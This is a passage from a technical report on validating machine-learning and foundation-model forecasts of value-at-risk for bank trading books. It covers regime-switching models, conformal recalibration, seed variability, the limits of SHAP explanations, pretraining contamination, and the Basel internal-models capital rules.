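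For the S&P 500, the ratio of the highest VaR estimate to the lowest averaged 1.76 from 1974 to 2012. It peaked at 9.5 around the 1987 crash, 4.7 during the 1998 crisis and 6.7 during the 2007–2009 recession. If the lowest estimate for the example book were $2.33 million, the highest would be $4.1 million at the average ratio and $15.7 million at the 2007–2009 peak. At that peak, a chief risk officer with a $2.5 million limit could use the lowest estimate to justify leaving the book alone or the highest to justify selling five-sixths of it.

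Some of this disagreement arises because estimates from methods that weight recent days heavily rise sooner than others. Danielsson and colleagues think that how models are selected also contributes. Banks and researchers keep models that perform well in ordinary times, so the models in use give similar estimates in those times, and calm data do not reveal that they treat large shocks differently. No method consistently gave the highest or lowest estimate, so a bank could not have corrected for the disagreement by always choosing the same one.

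None of the six methods was a neural network. Adding one could not have narrowed the range, because the ratio depends only on the two extremes. The argument about survival also applies to networks that differ only in their random seeds. A developer who keeps every network that performs well on calm validation data has not tested whether those networks agree when volatility triples.

### Models that switch between regimes

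If markets alternate between calm and turbulence, a model can represent the two conditions separately. A hidden Markov model assumes that the market is always in one of a few states, which nobody observes directly. Each state has its own distribution of returns, and there is a fixed probability of moving from one state to another from one day to the next. The model uses each new return to update the probability that the market is in each state.

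Suppose the calm state has a volatility of 1% and the turbulent state 3%, and the current probability of turbulence is 1%. The 99% VaR of the example book is about $2.4 million. The book then loses 3% in a day. A loss of that size is 18 times as likely in the turbulent state as in the calm one, so the probability of turbulence rises to about 16%. If turbulence usually lasts several weeks, the next day's VaR is about $4.6 million. GARCH would raise it only to $2.98 million.

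The model can respond this quickly only if it already has a suitable state. If its most turbulent state has a volatility of 2%, VaR cannot exceed $4.65 million. If actual volatility were 3%, losses would exceed that figure on 6% of days.

*Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* tested such models on an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, using six successive test periods. The models passed Christoffersen's joint test in 19 of 24 combinations of model and period. The failures were concentrated in the COVID-19 crash of 2020 and the start of US interest-rate rises in 2022. In those two periods, every model, including GARCH, also failed a separate comparison of simulated with actual returns.

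Refitting the models more often did not help in those periods, because the new conditions arrived before there were data on them, but it did help when markets changed more slowly. In a test on 30 individual stocks, refitting the model every quarter raised the median share of simulated return histories that matched the actual distribution from 69% to 85%. Models can also do badly when markets become calmer. One fitted to data from 1994–2004 matched the quiet market of 2004–2006 in only 3% to 5% of simulations.

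Ye and Borde's network uses regimes more cautiously. They first train an ordinary network on each stock's own history and then freeze its weights. Four small networks, called experts, learn corrections to its forecast, which start at zero. A gate uses the stock's data, together with market-wide and stock-specific volatility, to set the weight of each correction. Market volatility can therefore affect the forecast only by changing the mix of corrections. None of the 30 training runs on US stocks collapsed.

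The main measure in the test is the rank correlation between forecast and actual volatility across stocks on each day. The table shows how much higher this correlation was for the gated network than for an ordinary network of similar size.

| Market condition | Trading days | Gain in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test, April 2018 to October 2025 | 1,890 | 0.0048 |
| Most volatile tenth of days | 189 | 0.0207 |
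| COVID-19 crisis, February to June 2020 | 104 | 0.0322 |
| Falling market of 2022 | 251 | 0.0079 |
| Within ten days of a change of regime | 826 | 0.0031 |

The gains were largest in sustained turbulence and below average around changes of regime, when a risk manager needs help most. However, the last row covers 44% of all days, so it includes many minor changes as well as the start of a crisis. Rank correlation is also a poor guide to VaR, because it measures only how well the network ranks stocks by risk. A network could rank them perfectly while underestimating every stock's volatility.

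The direct evidence on VaR is more modest. On the most volatile days, Kupiec's test rejected the gated network's 99% VaR for 6.2% of stocks, compared with 7.1% for the ordinary network. The regime variables seem to contribute little, since removing them lowered the rank correlation only from 0.5469 to 0.5466. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning small corrections to a frozen forecast.

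Wood and colleagues' *DeRegiME* also blends regimes, each with its own scale and tail thickness, and lets the blend vary with the forecast horizon. On ten datasets, it improved the average logarithmic score by 20% over the best alternative output layer, but a good average score does not guarantee an accurate forecast of the 1% tail.

### Shorter windows and stressed calibration

A simpler way to make a model respond sooner is to discard old data. After 20 turbulent days, historical simulation with a 60-day window would put the example book's VaR at about $5.6 million, compared with $3.5 million with a 250-day window. But a 99% VaR from 60 days of data is roughly the worst loss in the window. In a calm market that loss averages $2.3 million, which is the correct VaR, but its standard deviation is about $0.45 million, so VaR would move by a fifth or more even when risk had not changed. EU banks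 cannot use a 60-day window to calculate capital requirements, because the minimum is a year.

This trade-off is harsher for a network because it has more parameters to estimate. Weighting recent days more heavily while keeping older ones is a compromise, but it also reduces the effective number of tail observations.

Stressed calibration assumes bad conditions all the time, so it does not need to respond quickly. The bank estimates VaR from the worst year it can find. If volatility was 3% in that year, the stressed VaR of the example book is always $6.98 million, and a tripling of volatility produces no extra exceptions. This is useful for capital, which should be in place before a crisis, but much less useful for daily trading limits, because the figure does not change when the market does.

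The approach also assumes that the next crisis will be no worse than the one in the data. Before 2020, stressed VaR almost always used data from 2008. Yet on 12 March 2020 the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by S&P 500 options, rose by 24.9 points, while the 99th percentile of its daily moves in the earlier crisis was 7.0. Danielsson and colleagues also object that models disagree most about the worst periods, so calibrating to one carries that disagreement into calm times, when it would otherwise be small.

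### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal methods correct a model's forecasts without changing the model. They set the size of the correction from the model's past errors, so they work with any model, including an opaque one. Their basic guarantee requires past and future errors to be interchangeable, which they are not after a regime change. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021 to address this problem.

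Their method adjusts the tail probability that the bank asks the model for. Let α be the target, here 1%, and αₜ the working level on day t. After each day, the bank computes

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 after an exception and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. An exception lowers the working level and so raises VaR. Each day without an exception lets VaR fall slightly.

With a step size of 0.005, each exception lowers the level by 0.005 × 0.99, or 0.495 percentage points. The table shows how three exceptions in a row would change the example book's VaR if the underlying forecast is normal and its volatility stays at 1%.

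| Exceptions in a row | Working level | VaR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $2.33 million |
| One | 0.505% | $2.57 million |
| Two | 0.01% | $3.72 million |
| Three | −0.485% | unbounded |

If volatility has tripled, a VaR of $3.72 million is still far too low, and losses would exceed it on 11% of days. A third exception pushes the level, which is the method's target probability of an exception, below zero. No finite loss has a negative probability of being exceeded, so VaR becomes infinite. Each day without an exception raises the level by only 0.005 percentage points, so it takes 97 trading days without another exception to return to zero and 297 to return to 1%. A bank that estimates the quantile from 250 past errors has too little data even sooner, because the quantile for a level of 0.01% lies beyond the largest error.

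The infinite VaR is what makes the method's guarantee work. Adding up the daily adjustments over T days gives

number of exceptions = αT + (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/γ, with t = T

VaR is infinite while the working level is below zero, so no exception can occur then and the level can never fall more than one step below zero. Over 250 days, the formula therefore allows at most 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 exceptions, which in practice means five, whatever the market does. If the bank replaces infinity with a large but finite figure, it can use the forecast to set limits again, but a loss can exceed that figure and the guarantee no longer holds. A smaller step size makes infinite VaR rarer but slows the response. With a step size of 0.001, it would take 11 exceptions in a row to push the level below zero.

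In Schmitt's test, adaptive conformal inference cut the exception rate of the boosted trees from 4.05% to 1.14%, mainly by raising average VaR from $1.98 million to $3.79 million for a $100 million portfolio. The rate for historical simulation fell from 1.83% to 1.48%, but was still 2.29% on the most volatile fifth of days. The method adjusts VaR only after exceptions have occurred, so the bank still takes the losses at the start of every turbulent period. With GARCH, exceptions shifted to calm markets, with a rate of 2.85% on the calmest fifth of days and 0.29% on the most volatile fifth.

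Schmitt proposes a correction that does not have to wait for exceptions. It gives more weight to past errors that are recent and occurred at similar levels of volatility. Applied to historical simulation, it reduced the exception rate on the most volatile days to 0.86%, but raised average VaR from $3.41 million to $5.21 million. Exceptions still clustered, and on this index none of the corrections made historical simulation pass a regression test similar to the CAViaR test. *Proxy-Reliance Control in Conformal Recalibration of One-Sided Value-at-Risk* (2026) describes further variants being tried, for example on crypto-assets. These methods can widen a forecast that is too narrow, but they cannot add information about risk that is missing from both the underlying model and the recent errors.

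### When the forecasts move the market

Danielsson and colleagues argue that much market volatility comes from the behaviour of market participants, including their response to their own risk models. All the remedies above assume that volatility arises independently of what banks do.

In the earlier example, the GARCH model forces a desk with a $2.5 million VaR limit to shrink its book to about $84 million after a 3% loss. One bank's sales barely move the market. But if many banks hold similar positions and sell together, they might push the market down another 2% the next day, when it would otherwise have been flat. The GARCH variance would then rise to 1.82 instead of falling to 1.50, and the limit would allow a book of $80 million instead of $88 million. Each bank would have to sell another $4 million, when it could otherwise have bought back $4 million.

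Whether this loop dies out depends on how much selling each round causes in the next. If each round is half as large as the one before, total sales are 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 times the first round. If each is 0.8 times as large, the total is five times the first round. If each is at least as large as the one before, the selling continues until something outside the loop stops it, such as buyers with no VaR limit or managers who relax the limits.

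Capital rules can add to the pressure to sell. Abboud and colleagues calculate that, without intervention, the exceptions of March 2020 would have raised banks' market-risk requirements by $3.3 billion, at a time when losses may already have depleted their capital. But banks do not always sell when their requirements rise. JPMorgan Chase's trading assets reached a record $888 billion in June 2025, the end of the quarter in which its exceptions triggered the higher multiplier. Global Trading points out that unwinding positions of that size could create the volatility that the penalty is meant to discourage.

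AI could strengthen the loop by making banks' models more alike. Networks at different banks may learn from the same price histories with the same loss functions. Several banks could also use the same time-series foundation model without further training, and would then get identical volatility forecasts from identical price histories. Their models would understate risk at the same time, encouraging all the banks to build up positions. The models would also raise VaR at the same time, making all the banks sell. Each bank's validators could approve its model without noticing this danger, because it depends on which models other banks use.

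The evidence for this is indirect. The results of six standard methods differed by a factor of almost seven in 2007–2009, so banks using different methods would have reached their limits at different times. A shared model would remove that difference in timing. How fast the model responds also matters. In the example above, a bank using GARCH would have to cut its book to about $56 million within five days of volatility tripling, while a bank using historical simulation would hardly have to sell. After 20 days, the first bank's book would be $42 million and the second's $71 million. A network that responds as fast as GARCH would give each bank a more accurate VaR, but if every bank used one, they would all sell within days instead of over months.

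One reply is that banks' models are already alike, since most EU banks with internal models use historical simulation. Networks built separately at each bank differ in their inputs, training periods and random seeds, so replacing historical simulation with them could make banks' models more varied. Even similar models cause simultaneous sales only if the banks hold similar positions and enforce their limits at the same time.

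A better model might raise VaR gradually as risk builds up, so that banks sell earlier and in smaller amounts, but it would have to detect a change of regime before large losses reveal it. The hidden Markov models failed when conditions changed suddenly, and Ye and Borde's gated network gave smaller gains than average around changes of regime, so neither study yet supports this possibility.

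## Validating a model whose reasoning cannot be read

A year of backtesting is often too short to tell a good model from a bad one, and even a model with a long good record can fail when the market regime changes. A validator therefore also examines how the bank built the model and how the model responds to inputs that are absent from the historical data. For a GARCH model, the validator can do much of this by reading three parameters, but a network requires experiments, and the validator should decide what counts as a failure before running each one.

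### Data, code and reproduction

The validator checks for errors in data and code first, because they would invalidate the results of every later check. For each of perhaps 50 past dates, the validator deletes all data after that date, reruns the whole procedure, including training, and compares the forecast with the one in the developer's backtest. If the two differ by more than rounding, later information may have leaked into the original forecast, and the backtest doesn't count until the developer has explained the difference.

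The validator can also train the network on simulated data for which the correct VaR is known. If the returns are normal with a volatility of 1%, the 99% VaR of a $100 million book should average close to $2.33 million. A figure that is always a fifth too low fails the test and suggests a mistake such as scaling a quantile twice.

Next, the validator tries to reproduce the developer's results from the saved data, code and seeds. Small differences are normal, because some processors add numbers in a different order on each run. But if the developer reported four exceptions and the rerun produces six, the validator should stop, because further tests might be of a different model from the one the bank intends to use.

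### Ten seeds, ten VaR figures

The validator then retrains the network with new seeds and changes nothing else. Suppose ten seeds give these VaR figures, in millions of dollars, for the example book on the same day: 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.2, 2.3, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.9. The table shows the results of four ways of choosing one figure when the trading limit is $2.5 million. The last column assumes normal returns, a true volatility of 1% and the same VaR every day.

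| Choice | VaR | Largest book allowed | Expected exceptions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $2.0 million | $125 million | 5.7 |
| Median | $2.3 million | $109 million | 2.7 |
| Mean | $2.35 million | $106 million | 2.3 |
| Highest | $2.9 million | $86 million | 0.5 |

Depending only on the seed, the traders could be allowed to add a quarter to the book or have to sell a seventh of it. The highest figure depends on how many networks the bank trains, so it is a poor choice even though it looks prudent. With this spread, the highest of ten would average about $2.8 million and the highest of 100 about $3.0 million. Using the developer's original seed is no better, especially if the developer picked it after seeing the backtest.

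The median is the best of these choices, provided the bank adopts the rule in advance and backtests the median itself. One collapsed network barely affects it, and a fresh set of ten would typically move it by only about $0.1 million. But if all ten networks share an error, the median will have it too.

The spread between seeds is also a finding, because the range of $0.9 million is 39% of the median and a backtest would be slow to show which seed is right. With normal returns, Kupiec's test needs nearly three years of data to have an even chance of rejecting a VaR that is always 10% too low. If the validator had set a maximum range of 20% of the median, this network would fail. Until the developers reduce the spread, the bank could base the limit on the higher of the median and the VaR from a simpler model.

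Published results differ on how much the random seed matters. Christensen and colleagues trained 100 networks with different seeds and found that the seed had a negligible effect. They ranked the networks by squared error, which can miss the worst failures. In Ye and Borde's tests, the mixture of experts that collapsed in 24 of 30 runs had a root mean squared error only 1.6% above that of the larger perceptron, and the collapse was visible only in QLIKE. Changing the seed can also change the models' figures without changing their ranking. *Deep Generative Modeling for Financial Time Series with Application in VaR* (2024) reran several models with five seeds on US dollar interest rates, and historical simulation came first every time.

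### Testing the inputs and setting conditions

To measure what each input contributes, the validator removes it, retrains the network with several seeds and compares the change in accuracy with the variation between seeds. An input fails this test if removing it makes no measurable difference, because keeping it adds a data feed that can break. An input can also do harm, and taking two volatility measures out of Ye and Borde's small perceptron reduced the number of collapsed runs from 22 to two. If accuracy depends almost entirely on one unlikely input, the validator should suspect leakage, for example from a field that the data vendor fills in later. The validator also has to remove related inputs together, because 20-day volatility can largely make up for the loss of five-day volatility.

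The validator next compares the network with a challenger model, for which Log-HAR with filtered historical simulation is a reasonable choice. The network fails if it is no more accurate than the challenger, since the bank would then be accepting extra model risk without gaining accuracy. The validator should not pick the challenger using data from calm years alone. In Brini's data, the HAR model that adjusts for measurement error had a slightly lower one-day QLIKE loss than Log-HAR before March 2020 (0.199 against 0.205), but a much higher one afterwards (0.248 against 0.192).

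Stressed inputs show what the network does outside its training range. If the validator triples every return in the window, VaR should rise to about $7 million. The model fails the test if VaR levels off at $4 million, and a VaR that falls as volatility rises is a worse failure.

Validators can use impossible inputs to test the software around the network. If a price feed freezes and supplies five returns of exactly zero, the system should reject the data and raise an alarm. If it instead reports a VaR of $1.2 million, the traders could double the book because of a broken feed.

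Finally, the validator writes down the conditions for using the model. For the example book, these might be:

- The bank uses the model only for one-day 99% VaR on shares and bonds, not on options.
- Five-day volatility is between 0.4% and 3%, the range in the training data.
- The ten seeds differ by no more than 20% of their median.
- If any condition fails, the challenger's VaR sets the limit that day.

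A condition that nobody can check before trading starts is itself a failure, as is an approval that names no fallback.

### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

None of these tests shows why VaR rose today. The usual tool for that is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides the gap between one forecast and the average forecast among the inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, set out the formula. With M inputs, let v(S) be the expected forecast when only the inputs in the set S are known. The credit for input j is

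φⱼ = sum over every set S without j of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. This amounts to revealing the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that j makes when its turn comes.

Suppose a network uses two inputs, realised volatility and the volatility implied by option prices, and estimates today's VaR for the example book at $3.7 million.

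| Inputs known | Expected VaR |
|---|---|
| Neither | $2.3 million |
| Realised volatility only | $2.9 million |
| Implied volatility only | $2.7 million |
| Both | $3.7 million |

Realised volatility adds $0.6 million if it comes first and $1.0 million if it comes second, so its credit is the average, $0.8 million. Implied volatility adds $0.4 million if it comes first and $0.8 million if it comes second, so its credit is $0.6 million. The average forecast plus the two credits is $2.3 million + $0.8 million + $0.6 million = $3.7 million.

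Ye and Borde's networks have 16 inputs, which form 65,536 possible subsets. SHAP software usually works from a sample of such subsets, and the explanation can change with the sample. In an example from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), a model rejects a loan application, and one SHAP run lists the amount of credit and existing credit lines among the main reasons. A second run on the same model and applicant lists savings, the checking account and credit history.

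### Why correlated inputs mislead

The next table compares three models that forecast the example book's VaR from yesterday's volatility and the average volatility for the week before, which are usually close. Both inputs average 1%, and today both are 1.5%. Aas and colleagues show that in a linear model with independent inputs, each input's credit is its coefficient times its distance from its average. The last column gives the forecast if yesterday's volatility had instead jumped to 3% while the weekly average was 1%.

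| VaR in $ million | Today | Credit to yesterday | Credit to the week | After a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 × yesterday | 3.49 | +1.16 | 0 | 6.98 |
| 2.33 × week | 3.49 | 0 | +1.16 | 2.33 |
| 2.33 × (2 × yesterday − week) | 3.49 | +2.33 | −1.16 | 11.63 |

The three models give the same output whenever the two inputs are equal, so they are hard to tell apart on calm data, but their explanations are completely different. The third model's explanation seems to show that high volatility last week made the book safer. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns of the same pattern, in which SHAP gives one of two correlated inputs a positive value and the other a negative one.

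These credits come from the version of SHAP that treats inputs as independent. For a more complicated model, this version has to run the model on combinations of inputs that cannot occur. If volatility over the last five days is 3%, for example, volatility over the last 20 cannot be much below 1.5%, but the software may still combine 3% with 1%. The explanation then depends partly on the network's forecasts for impossible inputs.

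The alternative is to estimate the unknown inputs from the known ones. When the two volatilities always move together, this gives each $0.58 million of credit in all three models. An input that a model ignores can therefore receive credit because it is correlated with one the model uses, as *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) also illustrates. The explanations now look consistent, but they hide the difference that would matter most after a jump. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two versions a catch-22.

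Kumar and colleagues also show that adding a redundant input changes the explanation. Suppose the developer of the two-input network measures realised volatility twice, from one-minute and from five-minute prices, and the results are identical. The second version of SHAP then assigns $0.37 million to each copy and $0.67 million to implied volatility. Implied volatility moves from second place to first, although the forecast is still $3.7 million.

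As one remedy, Aas and colleagues propose reporting a single credit for a group of related inputs. Recent volatility as a group gets $1.16 million in all three linear models. The group credit is more reliable, but it does not show which lag the model uses.

### Why an explanation does not validate a model

SHAP values add up to the forecast whether the forecast is right or wrong. If true volatility has doubled and the network still produces a VaR of $2.33 million, SHAP will divide the full $2.33 million among sensible inputs. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026), which applies SHAP to forecasts of stock volatility, states that SHAP values do not identify causes or show that an input improves the forecast. It measures improvement with out-of-sample losses.

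An explanation also covers only one day and one set of weights. A network whose VaR estimate cannot exceed $4 million can have a plausible explanation for every day on which VaR was $2 million. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained models that predict how companies ship goods and compared the five most important inputs after each training run. For a neural network, the average overlap between two runs (shared inputs divided by all inputs on either list) was 0.38, which corresponds to two or three shared inputs out of five. For two tree-based models, it was 0.76 and 0.80. A bank that uses the median of ten networks might therefore have ten different explanations for one VaR figure.

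More computing power would solve only part of the problem. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs cases in which even exact Shapley values assign credit to an irrelevant input and none to a relevant one. SHAP is still useful for finding what to investigate, such as a large credit for an input that should not matter. The validator then has to test the suspicion by changing or removing that input.

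### Readable models or tested performance

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions and then try to explain them. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be as complicated as the model, and a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also rejected the idea that a model must be opaque to be accurate, particularly when its inputs are already meaningful quantities. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. A validator can plot every curve and see what a volatility of 3% contributes to the output.

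The evidence on volatility mostly supports Rudin. Log-HAR has four coefficients and came within 1.6% of the best foundation model in Brini's comparison, and two readable extensions of HAR did best in Kılıç's. But a readable model can also be hard to interpret when its inputs are correlated. The third linear model above is completely transparent, yet its coefficient of −2.33 on last week's volatility is puzzling. Even so, a validator can calculate in advance how the model will respond to a jump.

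A method can be easy to understand and still forecast badly. Anyone can trace a VaR figure from historical simulation to particular past days, yet the method reacts so slowly that exceptions cluster in turbulent markets. A bank that rejects a better forecast because nobody can read the model exposes itself to larger unexpected losses. This supports judging models by their tested performance, but only where there is enough evidence. An error in a volatility forecast can show up within months, but an error of the same size in VaR can take years to detect, and no test on past data covers a kind of crisis that has not happened yet. The case for an opaque model is therefore much stronger for forecasting volatility than for forecasting the 1% tail. A bank can combine an opaque model with a readable method by letting a network forecast volatility and calculating VaR from that forecast by filtered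 historical simulation, which people can check.

In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) look for a compromise. They accept that SHAP and similar methods can be inaccurate and unstable, and suggest requiring several methods rather than one. They also note the irony that banks currently give opaque models a higher risk rating, so the models that are hardest to explain are the ones that need the most explanation. The BIS published the paper, but the views are the authors' own.

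They first propose that developers justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on simpler challengers in a variety of scenarios. Supervisors could also allow a model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explanation if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". In return, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly and accept safeguards such as frequent tests of whether outputs are stable and repeatable, closer human oversight, and circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions. For capital calculations, supervisors could restrict opaque models to certain risks or set a higher minimum for the resulting requirement.

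Few of the networks described so far would qualify for such an exception. Neither Tiny Time Mixers' lead over Log-HAR nor TimesFM's lead over historical simulation in 99% VaR is large enough. The network that gave ten different VaR figures would fail the repeatability test. The compromise also assumes that the bank can show the model performs better in the conditions where it matters most, and there is very little data from crises to show this.

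### Models from outside suppliers

When a supplier keeps the code and training data secret, the bank can still test how the model behaves. How much else it can do depends on whether it has a copy of the weights.

| Test | Bank's own model | Downloaded weights | Supplier's server only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect training data and code | Yes | Rarely in full | No |
| Reproduce old forecasts | Yes | Yes | Only if the supplier keeps old versions |
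| Retrain with other seeds | Yes | Only the fine-tuning | No |
| Stress the inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run a challenger | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Brini left TimeGPT, a commercial model, out of the comparison because outsiders could not inspect its weights and training data or reproduce the results. A bank that uses such a service can send it the same 100 price histories every week. If the answers change by more than the model's normal random variation, the supplier has probably changed the model, and the earlier validation no longer applies.

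The validator of a foundation model must also check whether the pretraining data covered the test period, and the documentation is often not enough to tell. Brini found that the published data descriptions for Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.5 and Tiny Time Mixers were for earlier releases. Sundial's developers included their own financial collection, about 1% of more than a trillion observations, but did not describe its contents.

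Information can leak even if the test series was not in the training data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on Germany's DAX index through the COVID-19 crash. The model could use what it learned to forecast the S&P 500 over the same weeks, because the same shock hit both indices. A validator who confirms only that the bank's own series is absent from the training data would miss this. Public datasets offer little help, since only 6% of the 401 that Meyer and colleagues traced had never been used to train any of 22 foundation models.

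If the bank has the model's weights, it can look for signs that the model has already seen the data. In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) briefly fine-tune a model on the suspect data. If the model has seen the data before, its loss should fall quickly while its weights barely change. Easy data can have the same effect, so they compare the result with those of other models that have not seen the data. They set the threshold so that the method flags none of the clean datasets used for calibration, so it may miss some contamination. The method also tests a dataset as a whole, whereas a VaR backtest may depend on a few weeks of crisis.

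*How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) compares rain gauges in the training data of Chronos, another foundation model, with nearby gauges outside it. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges in its training data. After allowing for differences in difficulty and for statistical uncertainty, any advantage from exposure was below about 6% of the model's loss. Yang and colleagues then planted copies of series in new training data. Exact copies became detectable after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, except in Moirai, where they were undetectable even after 320. TimesFM also responded to near-copies and blends, so leakage through related series is a greater concern for TimesFM, which Goel and colleagues adapted to VaR.

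Yang and colleagues' result concerns rainfall, not volatility, and they warn that the audit of one model does not carry over to another. The size of the effect still matters, because a few per cent, though small for most purposes, would be more than the 1.6% by which the best foundation model beat Log-HAR.

Testing a model only on data from after its release rules out memorised outcomes, but the model can still have an advantage on the types of data it was trained on. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, tested 13 forecasting methods this way and found that pretrained models performed best on five of seven groups of series. Their largest lead was on visits to Wikipedia pages, which made up most of TimesFM's training data. On daily exchange rates, no method's results were distinguishable from those of repeating earlier values. A bank should therefore test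 a supplied model on the kinds of positions it holds, whatever the model's average score elsewhere.

Later data can also be easier or harder to forecast for reasons unrelated to leakage, so the validator should run the challenger over the same days. The bank should also keep a copy of the exact weights, or a contractual right to the same version, so that it can keep testing the same model. Until there are enough exceptions to judge the supplied model's VaR, a cautious validator could let it forecast volatility or serve as a challenger, while the bank calculates the tail itself.

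## Getting permission to use a model for market-risk capital

A bank can use a model to set trading limits once its own validators have approved it. To calculate capital with the model, the bank also needs its supervisor's permission, which depends on binding rules with fixed thresholds, so a model that is good enough for daily risk management may not qualify. A bank without permission must use the standardised approach, a set of formulas whose risk weights the supervisor prescribes.

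### Approval by trading desk

The Basel Committee's *MAR30 Internal models approach* allows a supervisor to approve a model only if the bank's risk management is conceptually sound, the bank has enough staff who understand sophisticated models, and the model has a record of reasonable accuracy. The bank has to submit a year of backtesting results, and the supervisor may insist on a period of live testing. For a neural network, the most convincing record would come from running it alongside the existing model for that year, so any capital saving would not start until the year was over.

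The bank then nominates the trading desks for which it wants to use the model. It may not leave out a desk just because the standardised approach would give that desk a lower capital requirement, and it must wait at least a year before nominating a desk it left out. The desks that qualify must together account for at least 10% of the bank's market-risk capital, or the bank loses the right to use internal models altogether.

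### From expected shortfall to a capital figure

The Basel Committee's *MAR33 Internal models approach* requires a 97.5% ES over ten days. The bank has to calculate it from ten-day market moves, which may overlap, and may not scale up a one-day figure. It then allows for positions that take longer to sell or hedge. Each risk factor (a market price or rate that affects the value of the positions) has a horizon of 10, 20, 40, 60 or 120 days. If ES₁ is the ten-day ES for all factors, ES₂ the figure for factors with a horizon of at least 20 days, and so on, then

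ES² = ES₁² + ES₂² + 2 × ES₃² + 2 × ES₄² + 6 × ES₅²

For a book exposed only to the credit spreads of highly rated companies, which have a 40-day horizon, ES₁, ES₂ and ES₃ are equal, and ES₄ and ES₅ are zero. ES is then √4 times the ten-day figure, or twice as large.

Suppose the example book's two independent desks trade shares in large companies and interest rates in major currencies, so every horizon is ten days. If returns are normally distributed, the ten-day ES is $7.39 million.

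The bank has to calibrate ES to the worst 12 months for its current portfolio since at least 2007. Some risk factors have no data that far back, so it calculates the stressed figure from a reduced set of factors and scales it up:

ES = ES(stress, reduced set) × ES(now, full set) / ES(now, reduced set)

The ratio cannot be less than 1, and the ES from the reduced set must be at least 75% of the full ES on average. Suppose it is 90%, or $6.65 million, and volatility was 3% in the stressed year. The reduced set then gives a stressed ES of $20.0 million, and multiplying this by the ratio gives $22.2 million.

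This formula greatly limits how much a better volatility forecast can reduce the capital requirement. If a network lowers its estimate of current volatility from 1% to 0.8%, both current ES figures fall by a fifth, so their ratio and the capital requirement stay the same.

The Committee also limits the benefit of diversification by requiring the bank to average the ES of the whole book with the sum of the ES figures for each type of risk. If the desks remain independent under stress, the ES is $17.7 million for shares alone and $13.3 million for interest rates alone, which add up to $31.0 million. Averaging that sum with the whole-book ES of $22.2 million gives $26.6 million, and the multiplier applies to this average. Default risk needs a separate model and adds a separate charge.

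### Risk factors with too little price data

The ES model may include a risk factor only if there are enough real prices for it. The Basel Committee's *MAR31 Internal models approach* requires the bank to find either at least 100 days with a real price in the past 12 months, or at least 24 such days with no 90-day period containing fewer than four. A bond that trades every second week would normally pass, but one that trades 30 times in the spring and never again that year would fail.

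A real price comes from an actual trade or from a quote at which the provider had to deal. A generative network that fills the gaps with plausible prices therefore cannot help a factor pass. If the factor fails, the bank estimates the loss from it over at least 20 days in a stress scenario at least as severe as the ES calibration. If the supervisor accepts none of the bank's scenarios, the bank must use the largest possible loss. These charges come on top of the ES figure and allow for little diversification.

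Networks can help summarise the factors that pass. The Committee lets banks compress many factors into a few, for example by using principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the original factors. A network called an autoencoder does something similar but can capture curved relationships. However, its combinations may be correlated, so the supervisor would have to decide whether it qualifies.

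### The profit-and-loss attribution test

A desk that exceeds the yearly exception limits described earlier has to move all its positions to the standardised approach. Each desk also has to pass the profit-and-loss attribution test in the Basel Committee's *MAR32 Internal models approach*, which compares two versions of the desk's daily result over 250 days. The first is the hypothetical profit and loss described in the section on backtesting, which the bank calculates with the pricing models behind its reported results. The second comes from the risk model, which may use fewer risk factors or simpler pricing formulas.

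The Spearman correlation measures how closely the two versions agree on the ranking of the days. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares their distributions. For every possible profit or loss, the bank calculates the share of days in each version with a result no higher than that amount. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. A desk is green if the correlation is above 0.80 and the KS statistic is below 0.09. It is red if the correlation is below 0.70 or the KS statistic is above 0.12, and amber otherwise.

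The table gives the long-run values for three faulty risk models, assuming normal results. Actual values over 250 days would vary around them.

| Fault in the risk model | Spearman | KS | Usual zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows half of each day's profit or loss | 1.00 | 0.16 | Red |
| Omits an independent factor with 36% of the variance | 0.79 | 0.05 | Amber |
| Shows 80% of each day's profit or loss | 1.00 | 0.05 | Green |

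A red desk has to use the standardised approach. An amber desk can keep using the model, but the bank has to hold a capital surcharge. If all the bank's approved desks were amber, the surcharge would cancel half of the reduction in required capital that the model gives compared with the standardised approach.

The last model in the table is a serious problem, because a VaR based on it would be a fifth too low, at $1.86 million instead of $2.33 million for the example book. The desk would have about eight exceptions a year at the 99% level and 15 at the 97.5% level, well within the limits of 12 and 30, so it could keep its permission for years while understating its risk.

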